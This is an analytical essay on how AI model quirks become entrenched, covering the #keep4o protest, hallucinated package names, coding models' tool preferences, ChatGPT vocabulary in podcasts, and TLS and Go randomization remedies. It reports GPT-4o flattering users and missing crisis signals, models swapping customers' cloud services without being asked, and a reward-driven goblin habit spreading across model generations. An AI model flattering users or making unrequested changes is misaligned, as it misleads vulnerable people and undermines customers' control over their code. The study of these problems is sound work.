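In 46 percent of the posts containing a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, while in 42 percent they asked for access to the model. Only 2.3 percent of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about switching to another model or reaching GPT-4o by another route.

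An AI model, GPT-4o mini, coded the posts. The checks so far cover only the reasons. They used a sample of 200 posts and one human coder, whose agreement with a panel of five models was moderate to good. Small differences between rows in the table therefore mean little.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 150 Japanese and English posts and comments from August 8 and 9, 2025, most of them from X. Of the Japanese ones, 78 percent (58 of 74) expressed attachment, against 38 percent (29 of 76) of the English ones. English speakers more often joked, insulted someone or criticized the company. Naito attributes the gap to a Japanese tendency to define oneself through relationships, but the study didn't measure this, and the two groups may have differed in age or in how they used ChatGPT. The coding was also less reliable than reported. Naito's labels differed from a language model's on 18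 percent of the posts, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.70, not 0.82. An error of that size is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap, so Lai's English sample may well understate attachment among users worldwide.

Anyone who posts under #keep4o already wants the model to stay, so the hashtag studies can describe the protesters' reasons but can't show how many users shared them. Counting posts also gives more weight to people who post often. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 28 percent of them. Wu's accounts averaged about ten posts each. People on X also write for an audience, and posts about grief spread further than posts about practical work.

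### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many protesters called GPT-4o's successors cold. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this by running three OpenAI models through 14 scripted ten-turn conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Each model went through each conversation five times, and an AI judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

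| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the other two rows show clear changes in opposite directions. In one script, a 17-year-old discloses self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the crisis dropped to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

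Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misjudged what had changed, but their test is too limited to establish that. They compared GPT-4o with the smallest model of the GPT-5 family rather than the one that replaced it for paying users, and they used the API rather than ChatGPT. Wu points out that OpenAI never released a fixed API copy of the later GPT-4o versions that ChatGPT's users knew. The judge was a product of Michael Keeman's company, and nobody has yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. All three averages were close to 9, which left little room for a difference to show. A reply can also fully acknowledge someone's grief without sounding like the model that person had been talking to for a year.

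The results on crises are more useful because they concern something users would have had trouble noticing. A person in distress may find a reply comforting without realizing that it missed a warning sign.

### Prompts, attachment and distrust

Correcting GPT-4o imposed at least three kinds of cost on its users, and they respond to different remedies.

The first is the work of adjusting prompts and routines to another model. Eaman Jahani and colleagues measured something similar in 2024, using image generators that are now out of date. They gave nearly 1,900 people ten attempts each to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts. Each person was randomly assigned DALL-E 2 or its better successor, DALL-E 3, without being told which. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target. About half of the improvement came from the model itself, and the rest came from their prompts, which became longer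 and more descriptive as they saw what the model could do.

Someone who moved to the better model and kept the old prompts would therefore have missed about half of the benefit. But people adjusted their prompts within ten attempts and without instruction, so the change took little effort. They could compare each result with a target picture, though, and a novelist who works with ChatGPT has no such target. Even so, the small number of posts about work suggests that retuning prompts was a minor part of the protest. Retiring a model can also burden programmers whose applications call it, but GPT-4o stayed in the API.

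Users' attachment to a chatbot is harder to transfer to a new model. One of the users Lai quotes had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". The closest precedent is Replika, a companion app whose maker removed erotic role-play in early 2023. Lai cites research in which users experienced the change as the death of their companion. Keeman and Keeman cite a survey in which about 37 percent of Replika users called the chatbot a partner, so the change affected a large share of the app's customers. Most ChatGPT customers, however, used it for other things.

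Replika's maker gave in within weeks. In March 2023 it let people who had joined before February return to the old version, while newer customers got the restricted one. This preserved the old behavior for users who had adapted to it and kept new users from adapting to it too. OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o had much the same effect. Once GPT-5 was the default, few new users would have looked for GPT-4o in a menu, so the number of attached users could only shrink slowly.

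Some attachments may survive a change of model. Lai describes a study by Jaime Banks of another companion app, Soulmate, which shut down altogether. Some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service, but this made sense only to those who thought of the companion as an idea or a set of data they could move to it. Few of the #keep4o posts mention such attempts.

The third harm to users was distrust, which came from how OpenAI made its changes. The company didn't announce the April 2025 update prominently because it expected the effects to be subtle. It removed GPT-4o in August without a transition period. In September, its head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, so subscribers who chose GPT-4o could not be sure of getting it.

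Lai found some evidence that this was a separate grievance. Of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 percent also made claims about rights or consent, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no such language. Expressions of grief and betrayal were no more common in the first group than in the second. But the first group had only 31 posts, and the word lists may have produced part of the link, because Lai's examples of forced language include "removed without consent" and the examples of rights language include "consent".

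A company can remove a quirk and still reduce distrust by giving users notice and letting them choose when to switch. OpenAI seems to have concluded this, at least in part. In May 2026 it gave notice before withdrawing two older models from ChatGPT, 90 days for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5.

### Were users defending something good for them?

One view is that the protesters knew what they were losing. They described comfort, patience and help with creative work, none of which is a fault, and OpenAI partly conceded this by building friendlier styles into the later models. The other view is that GPT-4o was trained partly on users' approval, became good at winning it, and so gained defenders for the trait that most needed correcting. Altman expressed a version of this worry in an August 2025 post quoted in Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*. He wrote that most users can keep fiction and reality apart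 but "a small percentage cannot", and that an AI should not reinforce a fragile person's delusions.

GPT-4o's popularity doesn't show whether users missed a patient listener or missed being told they were always right, since either group could have written the same posts. Users who tried the April update before its launch also liked it, and their approval helped mislead OpenAI. But affection for a chatbot isn't in itself evidence of harm. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to follow people over months, ideally after randomly assigning them to a warm model that agrees too much, a warm model that contradicts them when they are wrong, or a cooler one. None of the studies of GPT-4o did anything like this.

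Much therefore depends on whether a model can be warm without flattering users. OpenAI's internal tests suggest that it can, since the company reported that making GPT-5 friendlier had not made it more sycophantic. Futurism wrote that OpenAI never explained how praising a user's question differs from flattery. The move to newer models also suggests that most people could do without GPT-4o, though many may have just used ChatGPT's default model.

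Users were most likely defending GPT-4o as a whole, including both a manner they had good reason to like and a fault OpenAI had measured. In August 2025, the company offered no way to keep one without the other.

### A delay of six months

GPT-4o's excessive agreeableness meets the first two criteria for lock-in. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model before April 2025, and from August it had a replacement that flattered users much less.

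It is not quite as clear whether an earlier correction would have met less opposition. OpenAI reversed the April update after four days and faced far less protest than in August, when people had been using the model for more than a year. But timing was not the only difference, because the rollback returned users to a version they already knew, while the launch of GPT-5 took away everything about the old model at once.

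The fourth criterion, that the quirk stays because of adaptation, was met for a while. OpenAI removed the model, then brought it back because people who relied on it objected. Cases where a quirk merely persists lack this kind of evidence. For the 189 days from August 8 to February 13, paying customers could still use a model whose main fault OpenAI knew about and had largely fixed elsewhere.

OpenAI then retired GPT-4o despite a larger wave of posts than the first. In the robotaxi example, the total effort needed to re-adapt grew every month because new people kept adapting. In this case it fell, because the default model had changed and GPT-4o's successors had adopted some of what users liked about it. Naito warned in 2025 that attachment could quickly end the period in which a company or regulator can change a system. For GPT-4o, that period reopened within half a year, at least for a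 company willing to disappoint the model's remaining users.

Some of the adaptation may persist in the newer models. OpenAI says that the protesters' feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If that feedback brought back some of GPT-4o's flattery along with its warmth, the quirk has persisted despite the correction. OpenAI would have to repeat its August 2025 sycophancy test on each successor to find out.

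## How do a model's errors and preferences enter software, text and later models?

OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but it couldn't recall the code and text people had already made with it. A quirk can persist after its model is withdrawn if people publish the output or build on it, others conform to that work, and later models learn from the result. There is some evidence for each step, but rarely for all of them with the same quirk.

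### A feature that ChatGPT made up

Soundslice is a music website whose scanner turns photographs of sheet music into notation that people can edit and play back. In 2025 its founder, Adrian Holovaty, noticed in the scanner's error logs that people were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations, as he recounts in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025). The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters. He was puzzled for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT and found that it was telling people to open a Soundslice account and import tablature there to hear it played, though Soundslice had never offered this feature.

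The company considered posting disclaimers but instead built the importer, which had been near the bottom of its list for the year, and told users about it in the scanner. Holovaty was happy to add something useful but felt "our hand was forced in a weird way". Willison, in a comment also titled *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, thought building the feature was easier than getting OpenAI to correct ChatGPT.

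Soundslice's adaptation made the false statement true, so there is no longer an error to correct. If ChatGPT stopped recommending the importer, the only effect on Soundslice would be that a small tool had fewer users. Holovaty knew of no earlier case. One company's anecdote about one feature can't show how often a model's mistakes affect a product.

### Package names that don't exist

Programmers install much of their code as packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes name packages that aren't in these registries. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples, then asked the models which packages the code needed. Of the 2.23 million names they collected, 19.7 percent were not in the registries. The average rate of missing names was 5.2 percent for commercial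 models and 21.7 percent for open-source ones.

To test whether the errors were random, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43 percent of the prompts and in none for 39 percent, so most of the invented names were either consistent errors or one-offs. For the other 18 percent, the name came back in some of the runs.

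Recurrence matters because anyone can add a package to these registries. If an invented name appears once, the programmer gets an error message and looks for another package. If it keeps appearing, outsiders can predict it, and somebody may register it. The same code then installs a stranger's software instead of failing, and checking whether the name exists no longer exposes the mistake.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package names. These rates are only loosely comparable with those from 2024, because Churilov counted only install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models for lists. Churilov's first figures were about a quarter too high. Many of the names first counted as invented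 were correct, because a Python package and the module inside it can have different names.

Smaller models still invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that 24.7 percent of the Python package names they produced were invented. Retrieval, which gives a model relevant reference material before it answers, cut the rate to 11.5 percent.

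An error that several companies' models share is harder to get rid of than one that only a single model makes. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81 percent of invented package names came from only one of their models. Churilov found 2,282 invented names, and the 104 that came from all five models account for 42 percent of all the times a model used an invented name. Replacing one model with another would therefore leave many of the most common errors in place. Churilov suspects that the models learned some of them from the same tutorials, which call a package by an informal name. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) concluded that newer models mostly invent one-off names, but it found only 47 invented Python modules, too few to say much about names that recur.

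About six months later, outsiders had registered 25 of the 2,282 names. At least one of these packages contained malware and another was a harmless reservation, but Churilov didn't inspect most of the rest. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names public during those six months. Outsiders didn't register the published names noticeably more often than the others, but the test was small and would have reliably detected only an increase of about tenfold or more.

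These names persist, but they aren't locked in, because hardly anyone has published a useful package under them. When an attacker registers one, developers have another reason to correct the error. That could change if somebody published a good package under an invented name and thousands of programs came to use it. The package that models had wrongly said existed would then be real, as happened with a feature at Soundslice.

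### Which tools do coding models pick?

A preference for one real package over another is harder to call an error. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks without saying which libraries (reusable collections of code) to use. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The prompt told the models to use some outside library, but other wordings gave similar results.

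The models also favored older libraries. They used pandas (released in 2010) in 58 percent of the tasks and never used Polars, a newer library for similar work that was gaining followers twice as fast on GitHub. For web servers, they chose Flask (2010) 88 percent of the time and FastAPI (2018) 9 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, choosing FastAPI more often than Flask.

Twist and colleagues then described five kinds of project for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust, a newer language designed for speed and memory safety. When the researchers asked the same models to rank languages for these projects, a model's top recommendation was the language it had used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations, so the models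 could evidently name better options than the ones they used.

In Arthur's terms, such a preference could be a new source of increasing returns. The more public code there is in a language, the better models write it, and the more reason the next programmer has to choose it. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models write popular languages better. They had five models solve 3,011 programming problems in nine languages, from Python to the rarely used Racket, and the models succeeded much more often in the mainstream ones. Gu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether AI increases the lead popular languages already had.

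AI will probably not simply preserve the dominance of established tools, because newer models sometimes choose different ones. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent 2,430 open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", to Anthropic's coding agent running on three different models. Such an agent installs the tools it recommends. Some choices hardly varied, and the agent chose GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 decisions about automated testing and release. Other choices changed quickly from Sonnet 4.5, the most conventional model, to Opus 4.6, the newest.

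| Task and language | Tool | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database access, JavaScript | Prisma (2019) | 79% | 40% | 0% |
| Database access, JavaScript | Drizzle (2022) | 21% | 60% | 100% |
| Background jobs, JavaScript | BullMQ (2019) | 50% | 56% | 40% |
| Background jobs, JavaScript | Inngest (2022) | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| Caching, Python | Redis (2009) | 93% | 46% | 29% |

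The percentages for database access come from about 15 answers per model in a single test project, and another Claude model extracted the choices from them. Even so, a fall from 11 of 14 to none of 15 is too large to be chance. A model's preference may be much easier to change than the effects of that preference. A project that Sonnet 4.5 set up with Prisma will probably keep Prisma after the next model stops recommending it, because switching would mean rewriting the code that uses it.

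*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that coding agents proposed to established GitHub projects. The agents used 3,988 different outside libraries, far more than models use in isolated tasks. But only 1.3 percent of the changes added a new library to the project, so most of this variety probably reflects what people had already chosen. The agents seem to follow a project's earlier choices, which keeps unusual libraries in use in old projects but also makes the first choice in a new project more important.

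Models also tend to choose old versions of the libraries they use. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) found that ten models mostly named a few popular versions, which were 9 to 31 months older than each model's knowledge cutoff. The same small set of versions with known security flaws appeared across all ten. Twist and Zhang, who counted specifying a version as good practice, found that agents did so for 75 percent of the libraries they added. This makes software more predictable, but it also keeps an outdated version in use until someone changes it.

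*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which models preferred particular cloud companies and sometimes replaced the service in a customer's existing code without being asked. A customer who missed the change could become dependent on a vendor they didn't choose.

None of these studies measures whether AI slows the spread of newer tools. Some evidence suggests that AI makes people more willing to experiment. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that programmers averaged 0.9 languages a month before adopting Claude Code and used about 2.5 more in their first month with it. Part of the increase came from the first piece of work they did with Claude, and the effect faded within a year. A more direct test would compare similar libraries released just before and just after a popular model's training data ends.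 If the later ones spread more slowly until the next model came out, the model would be a likely cause.

### Files written for AI agents

Programmers can override a model's preferences by writing down their own. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* lists user-controlled settings among the influences on an agent's choices, along with training data, the existing project and vendors. Many projects now include a file of instructions for agents, such as how to run the tests or which database to use. Some websites offer a similar plain-text guide for language models, called llms.txt.

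*Agentic Much?* (2026) used files and commits left by coding agents to date their adoption in 26,883 GitHub projects. Adoption grew fastest from mid-May 2025, slowed somewhat in the fall and sped up again in early 2026. Counting files shows how widespread agents have become, but not whether the instructions in them suit one model or many.

Anthropic's Claude Code looks for a file called CLAUDE.md, while agents from several companies read AGENTS.md, a shared format. Both files contain ordinary prose, so moving from one to the other can be as simple as copying the text. The file's contents matter more than its name. An explanation of how to run the tests, which is planned enveloping of the kind Floridi describes, is useful to any agent or new colleague and would remain so if the model changed.

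Some instructions compensate for one model's quirk. "Use Drizzle, never Prisma" might have been necessary with Sonnet 4.5 and would be redundant but harmless with Opus 4.6. A warning repeated in capital letters for a model that tended to ignore it could cause trouble if the successor took it too literally. A programmer can delete such a line in seconds, so one file creates almost no lock-in. The difficulty is remembering why the line is there, especially after several people and models have worked on the project.

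### A nonsense phrase in the training data

Text is harder to update than a project file because copies end up in many places. In early 2025, scientists noticed the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in published papers. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s, in which scanning software had read across two columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron". Decades later it appeared in two Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

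The researchers gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. The most likely source is Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use for training. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers, and the publisher Elsevier had tried to justify it in one of them before issuing a correction.

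This is a single phrase, and people and scanning software introduced it before any language model repeated it. Prompting a model with snippets of the original papers also makes the error more likely, so the test doesn't show how often the phrase would appear in an ordinary answer. Snoswell and colleagues tested no models newer than 2024. They call the phrase a "digital fossil" that may be nearly impossible to remove, but their reasons are the size of the data and developers' secrecy about it. Nobody needs the phrase, so it doesn't meet the fourth criterion for lock-in, that the error persists because of adaptation.

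A filter that deleted every text containing the phrase would also delete the articles explaining that it is nonsense. A model trained on the remaining text would be less likely to repeat the phrase, but also less able to recognize the mistake if a user made it.

### ChatGPT's words in human speech

People who pick up a model's favorite words can also carry them into later training data. Written text is poor evidence of this because the words may come directly from the model. For example, *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found that medical preprints contained more em dashes in 2024 and 2025, after almost no change in 2023. The author thinks researchers gradually came to trust better models with their writing, but acknowledges that the data can't establish the cause.

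Unscripted speech is more informative because people can't paste ChatGPT's words into it. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since extended to April 2026) analyzed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be spontaneous. The study compared each word that ChatGPT favored with a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release, to estimate how often people would have said the word without ChatGPT.

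"Delve" is the best-known example. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, it appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology podcast episodes than expected. The rise was about 30 percent in education and business, with none in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

An experiment with 496 people showed how a chatbot's word choices might enter human speech. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. But the experiment took place in one session, so it can't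 show whether the habit lasts.

Podcast data suggest that some of the verbal habits people pick up from models don't last. In the last six months of the data, "delve" was 15 percent less common than expected in science and technology podcasts, and 35 percent less common in a sample of podcasts on all subjects. By then the press had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Yakura and colleagues think both contributed. People who avoid a word because models overuse it have also adapted to the quirk, and some may keep avoiding it long after models have stopped using it.

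"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected levels, possibly because they have attracted less ridicule than "delve". Calling even these words "locked in" would be an exaggeration, since speakers could easily stop using them. Their persistence matters more for future training data, because a later model would be trained on sentences containing them that people really did write or say.

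### From one model to the next

Developers also train models directly on text that earlier models wrote. OpenAI's account of the goblins in ChatGPT's answers describes a verbal habit passing from one generation of models to the next. The reward meant for the "Nerdy" personality scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above comparable answers that didn't in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. As these mentions increased under that personality, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

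OpenAI describes how reusing this output could have strengthened the habit. When training rewards playful answers that happen to mention goblins, the model produces more such answers, and some of them become examples for further training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

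This makes it plausible that GPT-5.5 inherited the habit through the training examples, but OpenAI didn't report training the same model with and without them, which would have isolated their effect. GPT-5.5 may also have acquired the habit from the faulty reward, which OpenAI had not yet found when training began. This evidence is one company's account of one habit, and such a conspicuous habit was unusually likely to be caught.

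When each new model learns from text written by the previous one, common habits tend to persist over many generations and rare material tends to disappear. Researchers call this loss of variety model collapse. Suppose a developer trains a new model only on 1,000 texts written by the old one. If the old model uses a certain word in one text out of 1,000 on average, there is a 37 percent chance that the word appears in none of them, and the new model then has no example to learn from. A habit found in 300 texts out of 1,000 will almost certainly survive at close to that rate.

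A habit tends to grow when selection favors it, but not through copying alone. Suppose 2 percent of a model's texts mention goblins, and the developer keeps those texts 1.5 times as often as the others to train the next model. The share rises to about 3 percent after one round of training and 13 percent after five. If half of each round's training texts come from people who never mention goblins, the share falls by about a quarter each round, despite the same selection.

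This is why human writing has seemed to be a safeguard. Yakura and colleagues argue that human writing is no longer independent, because people now absorb the models' vocabulary. The study's results suggest the safeguard is weaker but still exists. ChatGPT raised people's use of the words it overuses by tens of percent rather than many times over, and people eventually turned against the most famous one.

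Filtering can remove a habit that a developer has identified. In the same example, a filter that caught 90 percent of the goblin texts would cut their share from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. But if the developer filtered only once and left the selection in place, the share would return to 2 percent after about six rounds. OpenAI both filtered the data and removed the reward, which should prevent this rebound. It also had to decide which animals to filter, and concluded that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

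A word filter can miss a trait that doesn't depend on particular words. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favor owls, even though the researchers had filtered out everything else. The trait didn't reliably carry over when the two models were built from different base models. This hidden inheritance is therefore a greater concern when a company trains a model on the output of a closely related model than on text from unrelated ones.

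## What keeps a deployed system cheap to correct?

Developers could have easily corrected many of the quirks described so far before anyone relied on them, but at that stage they often didn't know a correction was needed. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow".

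Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people cite Collingridge's dilemma much more often than they engage with his advice. He recommended decisions that are easy to reverse, where a mistake comes to light quickly and the remedy costs little. When the cost of a remedy is unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they are abandoned. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones, even though large units are often cheaper to run. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how to give those people a say. The people affected by a robotaxi would include drivers who have never been its customers.

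Collingridge's examples included nuclear power stations and the space shuttle, which take years to build or alter. A developer can often patch an AI system in a day, so most of the difficulty of correcting it comes from what others have built around it. In the opening cost example, a fix stopped being worthwhile after month 9.5. Finding the quirk sooner makes that deadline easier to meet but doesn't move it. If people adapt half as fast, or if each adaptation costs half as much to redo, the deadline moves to month 19. Making the developer bear the adapters' costs doesn't change the deadline, but it gives the developer a reason to meet it.

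### A version number that stopped working

Internet engineers have dealt with this problem for years. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. A browser used to begin by sending the number of the newest TLS version it supported, and the server was supposed to reply with the newest version they had in common. But some servers closed the connection when a browser offered a version they didn't know. The developers of those servers had no sign of the fault until a new version came out.

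When browsers introduced TLS 1.2, connections to some faulty servers failed, so browser makers programmed them to retry with older versions, going back as far as SSLv3, the predecessor of TLS. An attacker could fake a failure to force a browser back to SSLv3, and in October 2014 Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack that could expose data encrypted with SSLv3. Over several years, most of the faulty sites repaired their servers. Firefox dropped the retries in 2015 and Chrome in 2016.

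According to Sullivan's *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, the fault then returned with TLS 1.3. In many measurements, over 3 percent of servers failed when a browser offered the new version. The designers changed the browser's opening message to give its version as TLS 1.2 and list the real versions in an extension, an optional field that servers are supposed to ignore if they don't recognize it. Most servers accepted this, but many connections still failed when Chrome and Firefox tried TLS 1.3 on some of their users in February 2017. The cause was middleboxes, devices that companies and mobile networks use to inspect traffic between browsers and servers.

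| Trial | Success with TLS 1.2 | Success with TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, February 2017 | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| Chrome, February 2017 | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Firefox, after the redesign | 98.42% | 98.37% |
| Chrome, after the redesign | 98.6% | 98.8% |

In Chrome's first trial of TLS 1.3, the failure rate rose from 1.7 to 7.7 percent because some middleboxes required fields that the new version had dropped as obsolete. The designers put the fields back, which made TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2, and the extra failures nearly disappeared. Chrome and Firefox could then turn it on for everyone. At Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, the share of connections using TLS 1.3 rose from 0.06 percent in December 2017 to between 5 and 6 percent the following spring.

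Cloudflare had offered TLS 1.3 since September 2016, so the browsers were about a year and a half behind. The old version number may never be usable again. Any browser maker could send the true number at any time, but its users would lose access to some sites. This comes close to lock-in by the four criteria, although the false number does almost no harm.

### Random values that servers must ignore

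Adam Langley, a cryptographer, compared the version number to a door hinge that rusts because nobody opens the door. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) describes a way to regularly exercise other parts of the protocol that are meant to allow change. The scheme reserves sixteen codes for encryption methods, and similar sets for other options, that will never have a meaning. A browser adds some of them at random to the options it offers. A correctly built server ignores them, as it should any code it doesn't know, but a faulty one fails immediately, ideally while its developers are still testing it.

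The browser's maker must decide how often to change the codes. Suppose a server mishandles one of the sixteen. If the browser picks a new code for each connection, one connection in sixteen fails, but a retry usually works and hides the fault. Both attempts fail only one time in 256. If the browser instead keeps one code for a whole software release, that release has only a one-in-sixteen chance of exposing the fault, but if it does, every connection to that server fails and somebody will investigate. Benjamin advised balancing the two approaches, and never retrying without the random codes.

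TLS 1.3 worked because its designers disguised it, not because of GREASE. GREASE is meant for servers rather than middleboxes, and it misses faults that involve a specific code. For example, TLS 1.3 happened to need extension number 40, but a security library used in some printers had already given that number another meaning. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, an assessment for the Internet Architecture Board, concluded that greasing had exposed faults in some TLS cases but was unproven more generally. They also observed that faulty software gets harder to correct the longer it is in use.

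Companies may hesitate to send random values because users tend to blame whoever made the latest change. *Considerations For Maintaining Protocols Using Grease and Variability* (Pardue, Pauly and Thaler, 2025) also warns that engineers may mistake occasional failures for ordinary network errors. If the values arrive too regularly, a developer may write an exception for them and still reject everything else. The paper advises starting to send random values while a protocol is under development, before failures can affect many people.

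Chrome later began to shuffle the order of its TLS extensions as well. Chromium's developers feared that servers would recognize Chrome by the fixed order and then make other assumptions about its behavior. About fifteen extensions can appear in roughly a trillion orders, so Fastly's *Examining Chrome's TLS ClientHello Permutation* predicted that almost every connection would look unique to tools that identified browsers by extension order. According to a forum reply to the user dochtman, Cloudflare switched to a method that ignores the order. If so, Chrome can now reorder its extensions freely, but people who want to identify it now rely on other features.

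### Shuffling the order in Go

The developers of the programming language Go used the same idea to keep programs from accidentally depending on the order of items in a hash table, which Go calls a map. The order used to differ between types of computer, so a test could always pass on one machine and fail on another. In 2012, Go's first stable version made the order unpredictable, even when a program went through the same map twice, so that code relying on it would break early. No tool could repair such code, so the developers recommended checking every loop over a map by hand. They found and fixed a few mistakes in Go's own standard library.

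In *runtime*, a request to Go's developers, ianlancetaylor (2013) explained that the shuffling left out maps with eight or fewer items, which still came out in the same order every time. People often used small maps in tests and didn't notice that the tests depended on that order. One developer objected that shuffling small maps too would reduce speed merely to prove a point, but the team went ahead.

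Go's developers were later able to replace the whole map design in version 1.24 (Go, 2025). A programmer working on the new map had written in an online discussion that the change would probably have been impossible if people had relied on the old map's order. In the same discussion, the Java developer smarks reported that shuffling some newer Java collections had let the team reorganize them twice without compatibility problems. These are the developers' own judgments, but both cases contrast with that of the fast hash function that Google's engineers couldn't freely improve.

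Shuffling also makes faults harder to investigate. In *The non-deterministic iteration order of Immutable Collections*, Spoor (2023) replied to a developer of the search software Elasticsearch whose team couldn't reproduce some of its own bugs. The team agreed that its code shouldn't depend on iteration order, but Java changed that order at each restart, so a bug could disappear when somebody tried to study it.

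In its own version of Java, Google randomized the hash order for each test run but used one fixed order across all production systems, according to a Google engineer's message quoted by Marks (2016) in *RFR(m): 8139233 add initial compact immutable collection implementations*. This exposed most mistakes during testing and made failures less likely for customers. The engineers could have asked other teams to repair thousands of dependencies instead, but *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* points out that they would have had to do it again at the next upgrade.

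### Could an AI system vary its behavior on purpose?

Language models already vary their wording, but this doesn't stop people from depending on their quirks, because a quirk such as flattery can persist across many phrasings. To discourage that dependence, a developer would have to vary the quirk itself, which is easiest when everyone agrees that the quirk shouldn't matter.

Formatting is a good candidate for deliberate variation. Suppose a provider promises to return a list of customers but doesn't promise any order. In a test mode, the model could shuffle the list and sometimes add an introductory sentence. A program that couldn't handle this would fail during testing, when its developers could see it, and the model's answers outside test mode would stay consistent. This would be equivalent to Google's compromise.

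Varying the answers in production would be much riskier, because small failure rates add up in an application that calls a model many times per question, as Tursio's does. Developers might also struggle to reproduce the failures, as the Elasticsearch team did.

Random variation works poorly when applied to a model's accuracy. Making a medical model's errors random would keep doctors from depending on a pattern in them, but it would also stop doctors from learning when to overrule the model.

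It could also be dangerous in traffic. In the crosswalk game with a penalty of −500, a car would have to drive on in about six of every thousand encounters to make pedestrians wait, including some with people who hadn't understood the warning. Varying how long the car pauses at an empty junction would be safer, but it would do little to stop people from pushing in.

### Releasing a system in stages

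A developer that releases an update to a few users first can find quirks before many people have adapted to them. The TLS trials, for example, exposed the middlebox problem while most people were still using TLS 1.2, and the designers could compare success rates before and after each change.

The first stage has to be large enough to reveal the quirk. If a quirk appears once in 10,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of containing it, while a trial of 30,000 has about a 95 percent chance. Somebody must also recognize the quirk as a problem, which OpenAI failed to do before it launched its flattering update.

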